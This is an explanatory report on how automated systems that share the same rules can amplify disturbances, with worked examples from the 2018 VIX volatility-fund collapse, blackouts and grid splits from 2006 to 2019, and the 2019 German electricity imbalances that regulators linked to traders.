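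Derivatives dealers relied on the ordinary currency market for prices, and traders in the ordinary market used derivatives to reduce their risks. The FCA estimated that this feedback loop made it 12% harder to trade in the ordinary market. If the loop-gain formula applies, that corresponds to a gain of only about 0.11. The estimate does not cover the futures pause or the sales linked to options, and it includes decisions by human dealers, so it doesn't show how much automated systems contributed. Their role in the fall is disputed, and nobody has established what set off the first sales.

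### When pauses help

The 2010 pause probably helped more than the 2016 one because it stopped trading in the market where most of the selling was happening. The sterling inquiry suggested that halting trading on some exchanges but not others may have made matters worse in both August 2015 and October 2016. A wider halt in the pound was hardly possible because no single exchange or regulator controls trading in it.

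The distance between limits also matters. In March 2020, US shares fell by 7% on four days, and each time a market-wide circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes. The index never reached the next limit, at 13%, on any of those days. This is weak evidence against the magnet effect, because investors may rush towards a limit 1 percentage point away but ignore one 6 points away. Still, the US halts show that a first halt need not lead to a second, although it did both times in China.

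Price bands have a more certain benefit, because assessing it does not require predicting how traders will respond to a halt. In 2010, Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent within minutes. With a 10% band, exchanges would have refused any trade below about $36 until the band had moved or trading had paused. The FCA listed circuit breakers among the tools that trading venues could use against sudden price moves.

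It is harder to show that a pause makes prices recover. Treasury prices reversed in October 2014 without a halt on the main bond platforms. If a pause had happened to start at 9:39 on the morning of the reversal, it would have looked like the cause.

### Funds that bet against volatility

On 5 February 2018 the feedback loop involved funds that had to buy more VIX futures as the price of those futures rose. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US shares to move over the next month, calculated from S&P 500 option prices. It usually rises when shares fall. Nobody can buy the index itself, but traders can buy and sell futures on it.

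Some exchange-traded products let investors bet on these futures. An inverse fund gains 1% when the futures fall by 1% in a day, and a double fund gains 2% when they rise by 1%. To deliver these returns, both funds have to adjust their holdings every day. Suppose each starts with $100 million of investors' money. The inverse fund sells $100 million of futures that it does not own, and the double fund buys $200 million.

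If the futures rise by 10%, the inverse fund loses $10 million and has $90 million left. The futures it has sold are now worth $110 million, but it should have only $90 million sold for the next day, so it buys back $20 million. The double fund makes $20 million and now has $120 million. It should own $240 million of futures but owns only $220 million, so it also buys $20 million, even though it bets in the opposite direction from the inverse fund.

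| Rise in futures | Inverse fund has left | Inverse fund must buy | Double fund has | Double fund must buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90m | $20m | $120m | $20m |
| 33% | $67m | $66m | $166m | $66m |
| 96% | $4m | $192m | $292m | $192m |

Either fund has to buy futures worth twice its starting assets multiplied by the rise. The BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) put the assets of the main inverse and leveraged volatility products at about $4 billion at the end of 2017. If all of them were inverse or double funds, they had to buy $80 million of futures for every 1% rise. The loop gain depended on how far those purchases moved the price. If it took $200 million of purchases to raise the price by 1%, the gain was 0.4. If sellers became scarce and it took only $100 million, the gain was 0.8, and every initial rise ended up five times as large.

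### The last hour of 5 February

Other traders knew that the funds adjusted their holdings just before 4:15 p.m. US shares fell by about 4% that day, so the futures had already risen and the funds would have to buy. According to the BIS, there were signs that traders began buying from about 3:30 to get ahead of the funds, which increased the amount the funds would need. Trading reached 115,862 contracts in one minute at 4:08, about a quarter of all those outstanding. The VIX rose by 20 points, its largest one-day increase since the 1987 crash.

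The best-known casualty was XIV, an inverse product issued by the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. Investors sued the bank, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set out their allegations in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021). The court had to treat those allegations as true at that stage. The investors alleged that a note worth $108.37 at the previous close was worth $72.59 at 4:00, about $20 at 4:09 and just over $4 at 4:15, a loss of more than 96%. The BIS put the fall at 84%. Both figures exceed the one-day loss of 80% that allowed Credit Suisse to end the product. Investors received $5.99 a note.

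The investors say Credit Suisse bought more than 105,000 futures in the 15 minutes after 4:00. They estimate a 4% fall in shares should have raised the futures by 15% to 25%, but the futures rose almost 100%. The bank had also issued at least 4.2 million new notes in the week before, an increase of about 39%, so each rise in the futures required it to buy correspondingly more. The same kind of buying had pushed up prices in 2011, 2015 and 2016.

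Credit Suisse's documents had warned that its trades could affect the index and that the notes' long-term expected value was zero. The lawsuit claims that the bank used this knowledge to destroy the notes deliberately and profit from their collapse. The court allowed the manipulation claim to proceed. In February 2025 a judge allowed investors to pursue it as a group, according to *Set Capital, et al. v. Credit Suisse Group AG, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, the law firm representing them. If the claim is right, the bank exploited the feedback loop instead of being caught in it, but the size of the required purchases is calculated the same way in either case.

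One safeguard increased the losses, though it did not add to the feedback loop. XIV's published value depended on an index from S&P Dow Jones Indices. When the index moved too far, a feature called Auto Hold kept publishing the previous value until an employee released the hold. Auto Hold was meant to catch bad data, but the SEC (2021) found that it froze correct values at several points between 4:00 and 5:08 p.m. and that staff did not release them. S&P Dow Jones Indices paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. For most of that hour, XIV's published value stayed at about $24 to $27, just above the $21.67 at which Credit Suisse could end the product. The investors allege that people bought more than $700 million of notes in that hour, thinking that XIV had survived.

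### How much the funds contributed

The price of VIX futures can also affect share prices. Dealers who sold futures to the funds protected themselves by selling E-minis, which pushed share prices down and put more upward pressure on the VIX. The BIS found that peaks and troughs in VIX futures came before those in E-minis that afternoon, which is consistent with pressure spreading from VIX futures to shares.

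Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen (2021), in *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, blame the combination of daily adjustments and the funds' large share of the market, according to a summary by the CFA Institute. Olga Maizels of the Bank of England, in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, more cautiously attributes some of the VIX's rise to the funds and notes that volatility in currencies and interest rates rose much less. A worldwide change in investors' expectations would probably have affected those markets too.

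A large jump in the VIX does not by itself show that the funds caused it. The index reached 66 in August 2024, and a BIS bulletin found that other measures of volatility did not rise as much. The evidence for 2018 is stronger, because the funds' published rules determined how much they had to trade and in which direction, and trading records show a surge of purchases at the expected time. This evidence establishes that interaction contributed to the rise, but not its exact share. The episode was also partly a common response, since the funds followed similar rules at the same time of day.

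Later that month ProShares, which ran the other large inverse fund, halved that fund's exposure to the index and cut its double fund's exposure to one and a half times the index. With these changes, a fund of either type with $100 million had to buy $7.5 million of futures after a 10% rise in the index, instead of $20 million.

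## Wind farms and small generators that disconnected together, 2006 to 2019

Power grids contain groups of automated systems that follow the same rules, and these groups are much larger than the group of volatility funds in February 2018. Manufacturers sell thousands of wind turbines and solar inverters with the same settings, often to comply with the same national standard.

Grid operators keep enough reserve power to replace the largest single plant that might fail, but many small generators can exceed that loss if they disconnect together. Suppose a grid has 2,000 generators of 1 megawatt each, and each is out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about 20 are out at any moment, and hardly ever more than 40. But if all of them are set to disconnect when frequency falls to 49.5 hertz, the grid can lose 2,000 megawatts at once, when it is already short of power. Shared frequency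 and voltage-dip settings contributed to the failures described below. Spanish plants that disconnected because of high voltage in 2025, and data centres that left the grid in Virginia, caused similar problems.

### Europe's grid splits into three

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. It had planned to do this at 1 a.m. the next day, but the shipyard asked for an earlier time. E.ON Netz did not tell the neighbouring grid companies of the change until 7 p.m.

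UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, from the association of continental European grid operators, describes what happened next. Power shifted to other lines, including one between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf with E.ON Netz at one end and RWE at the other. E.ON Netz's relay was set to disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know about the lower setting, though RWE said it had supplied the figure. At 10:10 p.m. the dispatchers changed the connections in a substation, expecting the line's current to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose by 67 and RWE's relay disconnected the line. Relays then disconnected other overloaded lines, as in Ohio in 2003, and 15 seconds later the grid had split into three areas.

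Before the split, the western area, which stretched from Portugal to part of Germany, had been importing 8,940 megawatts from the east. Without this power, its frequency fell to about 49 hertz within seconds. Large power stations had to stay connected down to 47.5 hertz, but wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants on local networks usually had to do so only down to 49.5 hertz. About 10,900 megawatts of generation disconnected, which was more than the lost imports and included almost 4,900 megawatts of wind power.

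Load shedding then cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand. UCTE attributes about 9,000 megawatts of this to the split and the rest to the loss of generators. More than 15 million households lost power, but the area's grid did not collapse.

If the generators' response counts as one round of a feedback loop, the gain was 10,900/8,940, or about 1.2. A loop with that gain would normally keep growing, but this one could not repeat because the generators that disconnected at 49.5 hertz could not disconnect again, and the large plants would disconnect only at much lower frequencies. The estimated gain is slightly too high because its numerator includes a Spanish power station of about 700 megawatts and generators that disconnected later in the hour.

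The north-eastern area had the opposite problem, a surplus of more than 10,000 megawatts that raised its frequency to about 51.4 hertz. Wind turbines producing about 6,200 megawatts disconnected, which helped bring the frequency down to 50.3 hertz. A few minutes later, the turbines began to reconnect automatically because voltage and frequency were back within their accepted range. The area still had too much power, so its frequency started to rise again.

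Operators in Poland and the Czech Republic reduced output from their power stations to make room for the returning German wind power. This increased the flow eastwards and overloaded several lines, one of them to 140% of its limit. UCTE considered another split a real danger. The operators relieved the lines, and the three areas were one grid again 38 minutes after the split.

Most grid operators had no live data on generators connected to local networks, so they could not tell how much power had disconnected or was coming back. UCTE recommended that small generators, including those already in use, meet the same frequency and voltage requirements as large ones. Interaction between automated systems is established in this case, because relays responded to currents that other relays had redirected, and small generators then responded to the resulting change in frequency.

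### Solar panels and the 50.2 hertz setting

The split happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing. A similar surplus on a sunny day a few years later could have been more dangerous, because Germany's connection rules required solar units on low-voltage networks to switch off immediately if frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule was a sensible precaution when there were few such units, but by 2011 units with this setting could produce on the order of 10,000 megawatts, while continental Europe's fast reserves were designed for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts.

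Switching off generators when frequency is too high normally reduces a disturbance because the loop has a negative gain, but switching off too many turns a surplus into a shortage. If a surplus of 2,000 megawatts had pushed frequency to 50.2 hertz and 10,000 megawatts of solar power had switched off, the gain would have been −5. The grid would then have been 8,000 megawatts short, nearly as much as western Europe was in 2006, and frequency could have fallen to 49.5 hertz, disconnecting other small generators.

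Germany changed the rule so that new units would reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 hertz, 10,000 megawatts of solar power would fall by 400 megawatts instead of disconnecting all at once. A 2012 government order also required changes to roughly 300,000 existing units. Some could follow the gradual rule, and others received different switch-off frequencies so that they would not all disconnect together. Engineers could make these changes without predicting which disturbance would push frequency past 50.2 hertz.

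### South Australia's limit on voltage dips

A generator's disconnection setting can also depend on how often a disturbance occurs. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres an hour struck South Australia. According to a summary of the official findings in a ministerial statement in South Australian Hansard (2017), two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines almost simultaneously, at places about 170 kilometres apart. The resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes.

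When voltage dips, a wind turbine cannot send all its power to the grid, and riding through the dip strains its electrical and mechanical parts. Manufacturers therefore programmed many turbines to count dips and to reduce output or disconnect after too many in a short time. The limit differed between models, but many turbines shared each one. With a limit of five dips in two minutes, for example, a turbine would continue normally after each of the first five, and a grid operator watching it would see no sign of trouble. If a sixth dip came within the two minutes, every turbine with that limit would disconnect together.

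The Australian Energy Market Operator conducted the official inquiry and published *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017). According to passages quoted in InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017), all operating wind farms rode through the dips until they reached or exceeded a pre-set limit. Nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds.

The missing power came from the neighbouring state of Victoria over the Heywood interconnector. Its flow rose to between 850 and 900 megawatts, well above its normal limit of about 600. Less than a second after the last wind farm reduced its output, a protection system disconnected the interconnector, leaving South Australia cut off with much more demand than generation. Frequency fell too fast for load shedding to work, and about 850,000 customers lost power across the state. Restoration began within three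 hours, and most of the load that engineers could reconnect was back within eight, according to AEMO (2016).

The blackout quickly became part of Australia's political argument about renewable energy. AEMO found that variation in the wind was not a material factor in the events just before the blackout. However, Lethal Heating's blog post *AEMO releases final report into SA* (2017) reports that AEMO had revised its early view that the changing generation mix played no role. Wind farms had different protection settings, and with fewer conventional generators running, the state had less inertia to slow a fall in frequency.

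AGL, an energy company with an interest in defending its wind farms, said that they had performed as designed and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. Both statements are compatible with AEMO's findings. The turbines could cause a blackout without malfunctioning, because the limit on how many faults they would ride through was part of their design. AEMO had not known about this limit beforehand because its grid simulation models did not include it.

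AEMO's modelling indicated that without the loss of wind generation, South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout, although AEMO could not rule out a collapse from later events. This kind of comparison is usually missing for market crashes, and here it establishes that the automated systems interacted. The turbines first reacted to a shared cause, the storm, and the interconnector's protection then reacted to the change in flow that the turbines had caused. Within weeks of the blackout, long before the inquiry ended, several wind farms had raised the number of voltage dips their turbines would ride through (AEMO, 2016).

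### A false frequency reading in California

Shared settings can cause a loss of generation even if the condition they are meant to detect never occurs. On 16 August 2016 a wildfire caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line in southern California, and solar plants lost 1,178 megawatts, although the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that inverters accounting for about 700 megawatts had disconnected because they calculated a frequency of 57 hertz or less, when the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

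The short circuit had briefly distorted the voltage wave from which the inverters calculated frequency. They were set to disconnect after 10 milliseconds, less than one full cycle at 60 hertz (16.7 milliseconds), so a distortion too short to affect the grid's real frequency was enough to disconnect them. Many manufacturers had chosen an instant response because they thought a NERC standard required it, but NERC considered disconnection below 57 hertz allowed, not required. Most of the other lost power came from inverters that stayed connected but temporarily stopped supplying current because voltage was low.

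The plants belonged to 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), so using several suppliers had not prevented a common response. The grid company and California's grid operator had found 11 similar cases by May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. Manufacturers recommended a longer delay before disconnection so that inverters would ignore such brief distortions.

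The inverters with false readings did not interact, since each reacted to the short circuit rather than to what another inverter had done. The real fall in frequency also stopped well above 59.5 hertz, where load shedding would have begun.

### Lightning in Great Britain

All of these problems occurred together in Great Britain on 9 August 2019, when a single lightning strike led to more than a million customers losing power. The lightning hit a transmission line north of London at 4:52 p.m. The line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later. Two other lines had recovered from faults in thunderstorms that afternoon without any loss of power.

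The company that balanced supply and demand published a detailed reconstruction, National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019):

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Megawatts lost | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:52:33 | Small generators disconnect after a jump in the voltage wave | 150 | 150 |
| 4:52:33 | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts output | 737 | 887 |
| 4:52:34 | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station stops | 244 | 1,131 |
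| 4:52:34 | Small generators disconnect because frequency is changing fast | 350 | 1,481 |
| 4:52:58 | Reserves halt the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz | – | 1,481 |
| 4:53:31 | First gas turbine at Little Barford stops | 210 | 1,691 |
| 4:53:49 | Load shedding starts at 48.8 hertz | – | 1,691 |
| 4:53:58 | Staff stop the second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |
| 4:57:15 | Frequency returns to 50 hertz | – | 1,878 |

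### Hornsea and Little Barford

Hornsea was producing 799 megawatts when the lightning struck about 200 kilometres away. Its control systems at first responded properly to the brief dip in voltage. But part of the wind farm's connection to the grid was out of service, which made voltage there easier to disturb. When the turbines' controllers adjusted output to correct the voltage, they changed it again, and the swings grew. The turbines then shut down to avoid damage, and output dropped to 62 megawatts in about a third of a second.

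A correction that overshoots slightly has a loop gain below −1. At −1.2, a 1% dip becomes a 1.2% rise, then a 1.44% dip, and so on. The turbines had the manufacturer's standard settings, which had worked while the connection was stronger. The operator, Ørsted, later updated the software so that the controllers would damp such swings.

At Little Barford, a gas-fired station near the line that the lightning hit, the steam turbine stopped because three sensors gave conflicting readings of its speed. Steam then had to bypass the turbine, and pressure rose too high. After about a minute, one gas turbine stopped automatically. Staff shut down the other half a minute later because of the pressure. National Grid ESO concluded that Hornsea and Little Barford had failed independently, though at almost the same moment. It had not expected either to fail after an ordinary lightning strike.

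### Small generators that mistook the fault for an outage

Many small generators had loss-of-mains protection, which shuts a generator down if a fault cuts its neighbourhood off from the rest of the grid. Without it, the generator might keep local wires live while repair crews thought they were dead. The protection cannot detect the separation directly, so it relies on indirect signs. One type detects a vector shift, which is a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave. Another measures how fast the frequency changes and was commonly set to trip at 0.125 hertz per second.

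A disturbance elsewhere on the grid can produce both signs. The lightning caused a vector shift, which disconnected about 150 megawatts of small generators. The combined loss of these generators, Hornsea and the steam turbine then made frequency fall fast enough to disconnect another 350 megawatts. This second group disconnected in response to a shortage that other automated systems had created, and made the shortage worse.

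National Grid ESO was holding reserves to replace 1,000 megawatts, the largest single loss it expected that afternoon. The reserves delivered somewhat less than promised but stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz, and frequency had started to recover when the first gas turbine failed. As frequency then fell below 49 hertz, more generators disconnected, along with some customers' equipment. National Grid ESO estimated the net effect as a further loss of 200 megawatts, which it had not expected and did not include in its total loss of 1,878 megawatts.

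Without the small generators' disconnections, load shedding would probably not have been necessary. The two large plants lost 981 megawatts in the first second and 1,378 by the end. The reserves had already held frequency at 49.1 hertz against a loss of 1,481 megawatts, so a smaller loss should not have taken it down to 48.8. A similar day, 1 July 2019, supports this, because frequency stayed above 49.5 hertz when a cable from Belgium failed and Britain lost 1,000 megawatts at once, with slightly lower demand and inertia. The conclusion depends on estimates because, according to the trade magazine Network (2020), local network companies lacked detailed monitoring of small generators.

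The energy regulator, Ofgem, gave a much higher estimate of the small generators' losses, between 1,300 and 1,500 megawatts over the whole event, as the trade publication Current±'s *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford* reports. The upper figure is more than Hornsea and Little Barford lost together. Ofgem's estimate would make the small generators even more important, though some of their losses may have come too late to affect load shedding. Whichever estimate is right, the episode involved interaction, because generators disconnected in response to a fall in frequency that earlier disconnections had caused.

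### Load shedding and the stranded trains

Load shedding disconnected 1,152,878 customers, who had been using 931 megawatts, or 3.2% of national demand. This was less than the planned 5%, but together with extra generation it restored normal frequency within four minutes. All customers had power again by 5:37 p.m. Newcastle Airport was disconnected for 18 minutes because it had not been registered as a protected site, but its backup supplies worked.

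The disruption lasted much longer on the railways, even though overhead lines continued to supply power to the trains. About 60 electric trains of two related types shut down around London when frequency fell below 49 hertz. Their specification required them to keep running for a short time at frequencies down to 48.5 hertz. Drivers could restart half of them in about ten minutes. The others had newer software that did not let drivers clear the fault, so each had to wait for a technician with a laptop.

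Passengers had to leave 23 trains, and the stranded trains blocked the lines for those behind them. Rail companies cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part, and King's Cross and St Pancras stations closed for several hours. The train shutdowns were another case of many machines responding in the same way. They did not worsen the power shortage, since a stopped train uses less electricity, but restoring the grid was not enough to restart the trains. Siemens, which had built them, began work on a software change to let drivers restart them.

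Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) records that the owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers. Two local network companies paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers before National Grid ESO told them to. Reconnecting early could have endangered the recovery. Ofgem had less control over small generators because most did not need a licence, so it recommended that the government consider licensing more of them.

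Engineers knew before 2019 that distant faults could disconnect small generators, so Britain already had a programme to change their loss-of-mains settings. National Grid ESO and Ofgem recommended reviewing the programme's timetable. The new rules required owners to stop using vector-shift protection and to set generators to disconnect only when frequency changed by at least 1 hertz per second for half a second. That threshold was eight times as high as the one that disconnected generators in August 2019.

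## Electricity trading and grid frequency in Europe since 2019

Power plant owners run their plants to deliver the electricity they have sold, so output follows trading schedules as well as protection settings. Trading programs could in principle disturb the grid if they all made plants change output at the wrong moment. Europe came closest to this in January and June 2019. Official inquiries found that trading rules or traders' behaviour contributed both times, but none traced a loss of supply to a trading program.

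### From the auction to the power plant

European companies can trade the same electricity several times before anyone uses it. In the day-ahead auction, they buy and sell power for each period of the following day. They can then adjust their positions in the intraday market as forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand change. This market has an order book, like a stock exchange, and in mid-2020 German traders could trade on it until five minutes before delivery. *Optimal Order Execution in Intraday Markets* (2020) adds that trading in many delivery hours at once had drawn attention to automated trading.

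Each company has to balance the electricity it supplies against the electricity it takes in every settlement period. In 2019 these periods lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, depending on the country. If a company falls short, the grid company makes up the difference from reserves and bills it at the imbalance price. A supplier that is 10 megawatt-hours short when this price is €60 per megawatt-hour pays €600. The charge encourages companies to avoid shortfalls as long as buying the missing electricity on the market is cheaper.

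### Why frequency swings on the hour

Settlement counts only the total energy over each period, so a company with an hourly schedule has no reason to follow demand within the hour. If demand rises steadily from 50,000 megawatts at 6 a.m. to 58,000 at 8 a.m., hourly schedules set output at 52,000 megawatts until 7 and 56,000 after that. Demand at 7 is 54,000 megawatts, so the grid is 2,000 megawatts short just before the hour and has a surplus of 2,000 just after it.

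In continental Europe, a gap of 27,000 megawatts would move frequency by about 1 hertz if the grid's response stayed proportional. This figure comes from ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), an inquiry by the association of European grid operators. Applied to the example, it gives the following results:

| Trading period | Jump in generation at 7 a.m. | Largest gap | Change in frequency |
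|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 0.074 Hz |
| 30 minutes | 2,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 0.037 Hz |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 0.019 Hz |

Power plants need time to change output, but ENTSO-E found that companies make the change as late and as fast as they can. Grid frequency can swing even if total generation is scheduled to stay the same. If a coal plant replaces a hydroelectric plant at 9 p.m., the hydroelectric plant shuts down within moments, while the coal plant is still increasing its output.

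The measured swings reached up to 0.2 hertz from lowest to highest frequency and usually lasted 15 to 20 minutes. On 24 January 2019, frequency rose 0.173 hertz above its target at 6 a.m., and on 6 February 2018 it fell 0.168 hertz below at 8 p.m. In the winter of 2018–19, swings of more than 0.1 hertz happened daily. They accounted for over 90% of all deviations of that size, far more than power station failures did.

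ENTSO-E wanted to limit the swings to 0.075 hertz. Continental Europe's fast reserves are designed to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, which would lower frequency by up to 0.125 hertz. If that loss occurred when frequency was already 0.075 hertz below the normal 50, frequency could fall to 49.8 hertz, the lowest level ENTSO-E considered acceptable. During a larger swing, plants would already have used too much of the reserve to cover such a loss.

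These swings occur when many market participants respond to the same rules. ENTSO-E blamed those rules and did not name trading programs as a cause. People trading by telephone would produce the same swings if they settled their accounts by the hour.

Shorter trading periods should help, but the evidence from the first attempts is mixed. Germany introduced 15-minute trading in 2012, and Italy required plants to change output more gradually. ENTSO-E lists both measures, along with mild weather, in its account of 2013 to 2016, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The swings then grew again. Most cross-border schedules still changed on the hour. 50Hertz (2025), one of Germany's four grid companies, reports that the day-ahead auction has since moved to 15-minute products across Europe. In the example, this change reduces the calculated gap by three-quarters, but the calculation doesn't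 show what happened to frequency.

Shorter trading periods also cannot prevent frequency deviations that have other causes. Continental Europe missed its frequency quality target in 2023, which ENTSO-E attributed to long-lasting deviations. Such deviations were also one of the two causes of the January 2019 incident.

### The frozen measurement of January 2019

At 1:25 p.m. on 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed between two substations on the German-Austrian border. It had carried measurements from four power lines to TenneT, a German grid company. The last reading showed 723 megawatts flowing to Austria, and TenneT's system kept using that figure.

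An automatic controller at TenneT adjusted generation to keep measured exports in line with planned exports. German wind output was 34,000 megawatts when the line failed, but fell to as little as 4,000 by the next day, and up to 330 megawatts were flowing in from Austria. The controller was still using a reading of 723 megawatts flowing out, so it calculated a surplus that did not exist and lowered generation. The error reached about 1,000 megawatts, and frequency was on average 0.03 hertz too low for 44 hours.

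Staff at the two companies that coordinated the continental grid noticed the low frequency at 10 a.m. on 10 January. They added up the imbalances reported by all the grid companies and got a surplus, which should have made the frequency too high. They concluded that some of the data must be wrong and asked all the companies to check theirs.

TenneT checked that afternoon and found no error. Its controller was supposed to receive two separate readings for each line, but both were copies of the same frozen measurement, so they matched. At 11 p.m. TenneT's staff telephoned neighbouring grid operators to compare figures. These matched too, because the staff were reading values from a different measuring point that still worked. They found the error only the next morning, when they compared the controller's inputs with the values from that working point, and corrected it at 9:37.

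By then the error had coincided with an evening drop in frequency. At 9 p.m. on 10 January, planned exchanges between countries changed sharply, by 3,300 megawatts for France and 2,400 for Switzerland. Generation fell faster than demand, and at 9:02 frequency reached 49.808 hertz, its furthest from target since the grid split in November 2006.

An automatic system in France then disconnected industrial customers whose contracts allowed it. It cut 1,250 megawatts of demand within five seconds and up to 1,700 within 30 seconds. A German grid company disconnected another 124 megawatts by hand at 9:06. Operators in Serbia had seen the frequency falling and kept a 300-megawatt hydro plant running past its scheduled shutdown.

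ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), a short summary of the inquiry, says that security of supply "was never endangered". The full report, however, says that plants had used almost all of the fast reserves, and that the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without disconnecting more customers. Both statements can be true, since no such disturbance occurred.

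The automated systems did not amplify each other's effects. The faulty controller was responding to a measurement that had stopped changing, and the power plants were following a timetable. Their effects added up, but neither caused the other. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* describes such errors as usually small and harmless until they coincide with a big swing in frequency or the loss of a plant. The French system did react to a frequency change that others had caused, but it reduced the disturbance.

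### Germany's missing electricity in June 2019

Traders' incentives played a much larger part five months later. On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, Germany needed more reserve power than its grid companies were holding. The companies maintained the supply by buying electricity on the exchange and importing more from neighbouring countries.

Germany had enough power stations. In *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (2019), an answer to members of parliament, the German government said that another 7,000 megawatts of generation and flexible demand were available on 25 June. The shortage arose because companies had not secured enough electricity to cover what they had sold or what their customers used.

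The grid companies' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), attributed the imbalances to a combination of weather and trading. On 6 and 12 June, a fast-moving storm front made forecasts less accurate, mainly for wind power. On 25 June the forecasts were good but the shortage was still severe, which suggested that traders' behaviour was a cause. The government went further, saying that forecast errors by renewable generators did not explain the unusual imbalances on any of the days.

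Electricity for single quarter-hours had cost up to €1,300 per megawatt-hour on the intraday market, while hourly prices stayed moderate. A rule linked the imbalance price to the hourly price but not to the quarter-hourly one, so leaving a shortage could cost less than buying electricity to cover it.

If a trader with no electricity to deliver sells 100 megawatts for a quarter of an hour, or 25 megawatt-hours, at €1,300 per megawatt-hour, the sale brings in €32,500. If the imbalance price is then €400 per megawatt-hour, the trader pays €10,000 for the missing electricity and keeps €22,500. At the same prices, buying the electricity it needs costs an honestly short supplier more than paying the imbalance price.

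This could have created a feedback loop, since the grid companies were themselves buying on the exchange to cover the shortage. In a hypothetical case where 40% of the electricity they bought did not exist, buying 1,000 megawatts would leave them 400 short, buying those 400 would leave them 160 short, and so on. They would have to buy about 1,670 megawatts to obtain 1,000, and their purchases would push up the price, making such sales more attractive. The grid companies asked for an investigation into whether sellers had delivered the electricity the companies bought.

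Poor information may have added to the problem. Statkraft, a Norwegian energy company that trades in Germany, complained that the balance published on 25 June showed an apparent surplus because it left out emergency measures the grid companies had already taken. A trader who cut generation in response would have made the shortage worse. Statkraft had reason to stress this because it was under scrutiny for its own imbalances.

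### What the regulator found

Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020), concluded that the imbalances were too severe to be explained by the usual causes, such as power station failures or changes in wind and sunshine. It found that five companies, including Statkraft, had not balanced their accounts properly, a finding that amounted to a warning. Some companies had registered forecasts that included electricity they did not have.

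The regulator also searched more than 100 million pieces of data for market manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) announced proceedings against three companies over 21 suspicious trading situations. A year later, the regulator fined two of them, Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax Energy €175,000, for offering electricity that they neither had nor meant to obtain. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021), they made these offers shortly before delivery, when the exchange price was high enough for them to predict that it would exceed the imbalance price. The fines were still open to appeal at the time.

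None of these announcements mentions trading programs. Programs may well have placed some of the orders, because the trades came in the last minutes of a fast market and a rule that compares two prices is easy to automate. But a person could have followed the same rule, and nobody has published evidence that would settle whether interaction between automated systems played a role. The regulator did establish that companies had a financial reason to make the shortage worse and that at least two of them acted on it.

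Power market experts quoted by Clean Energy Wire put much of the blame on the rules for reserve power. At the time, reserve auctions favoured bidders who asked little for the energy they delivered, which also kept the imbalance price low. Germany returned to its earlier auction method at the end of July, and the government reported noticeably higher imbalance prices and better discipline among traders. The grid companies had already brought forward a planned increase in reserves and raised one type by about 1,000 megawatts. These remedies would work equally well whether the traders are people or programs, because they remove the profit from selling electricity the traders do not have.

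### When a power exchange fails

On 12 June the exchange EPEX Spot also carried out maintenance from 9 to 10 a.m., just as solar output was climbing. Traders had few chances to correct their forecasts on the exchange, although they could still trade directly with each other. The maintenance therefore contributed to that day's shortage, separately from any forecast errors or dishonest trading.

Failures in the day-ahead auction have had more visible effects on prices. Exchanges across Europe normally pool their orders, and a shared program matches them and decides how much power crosses each border. Technical faults separated EPEX Spot from this joint auction on 7 June 2019 and again on 25 June 2024. Buyers on EPEX Spot could then trade only with sellers on the same exchange, so they might miss cheap electricity on sale elsewhere. In 2024 the German price on EPEX Spot rose above €2,000 per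 megawatt-hour for electricity delivered in one hour of the following day.

These events disrupted prices but did not cause power failures. An auction determines who pays whom and gives plants a first schedule, which companies can still change in the intraday market. A separated auction resembles the Knight Capital case more than the flash crash because the trouble starts with a fault at one organisation.

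### Batteries and chargers that follow prices

Home batteries, car chargers and solar plants can now respond to electricity prices automatically. As an example of what might go wrong, Chiodo and Müller describe appliances that all start at two in the morning. They compare this with the surge in British demand when a popular television programme ends and viewers put their kettles on. Grid operators can prepare for that surge using the broadcast schedule, but they have no such schedule for millions of separately controlled devices. A blackout caused by these devices might also take down the communication networks needed to switch them off.

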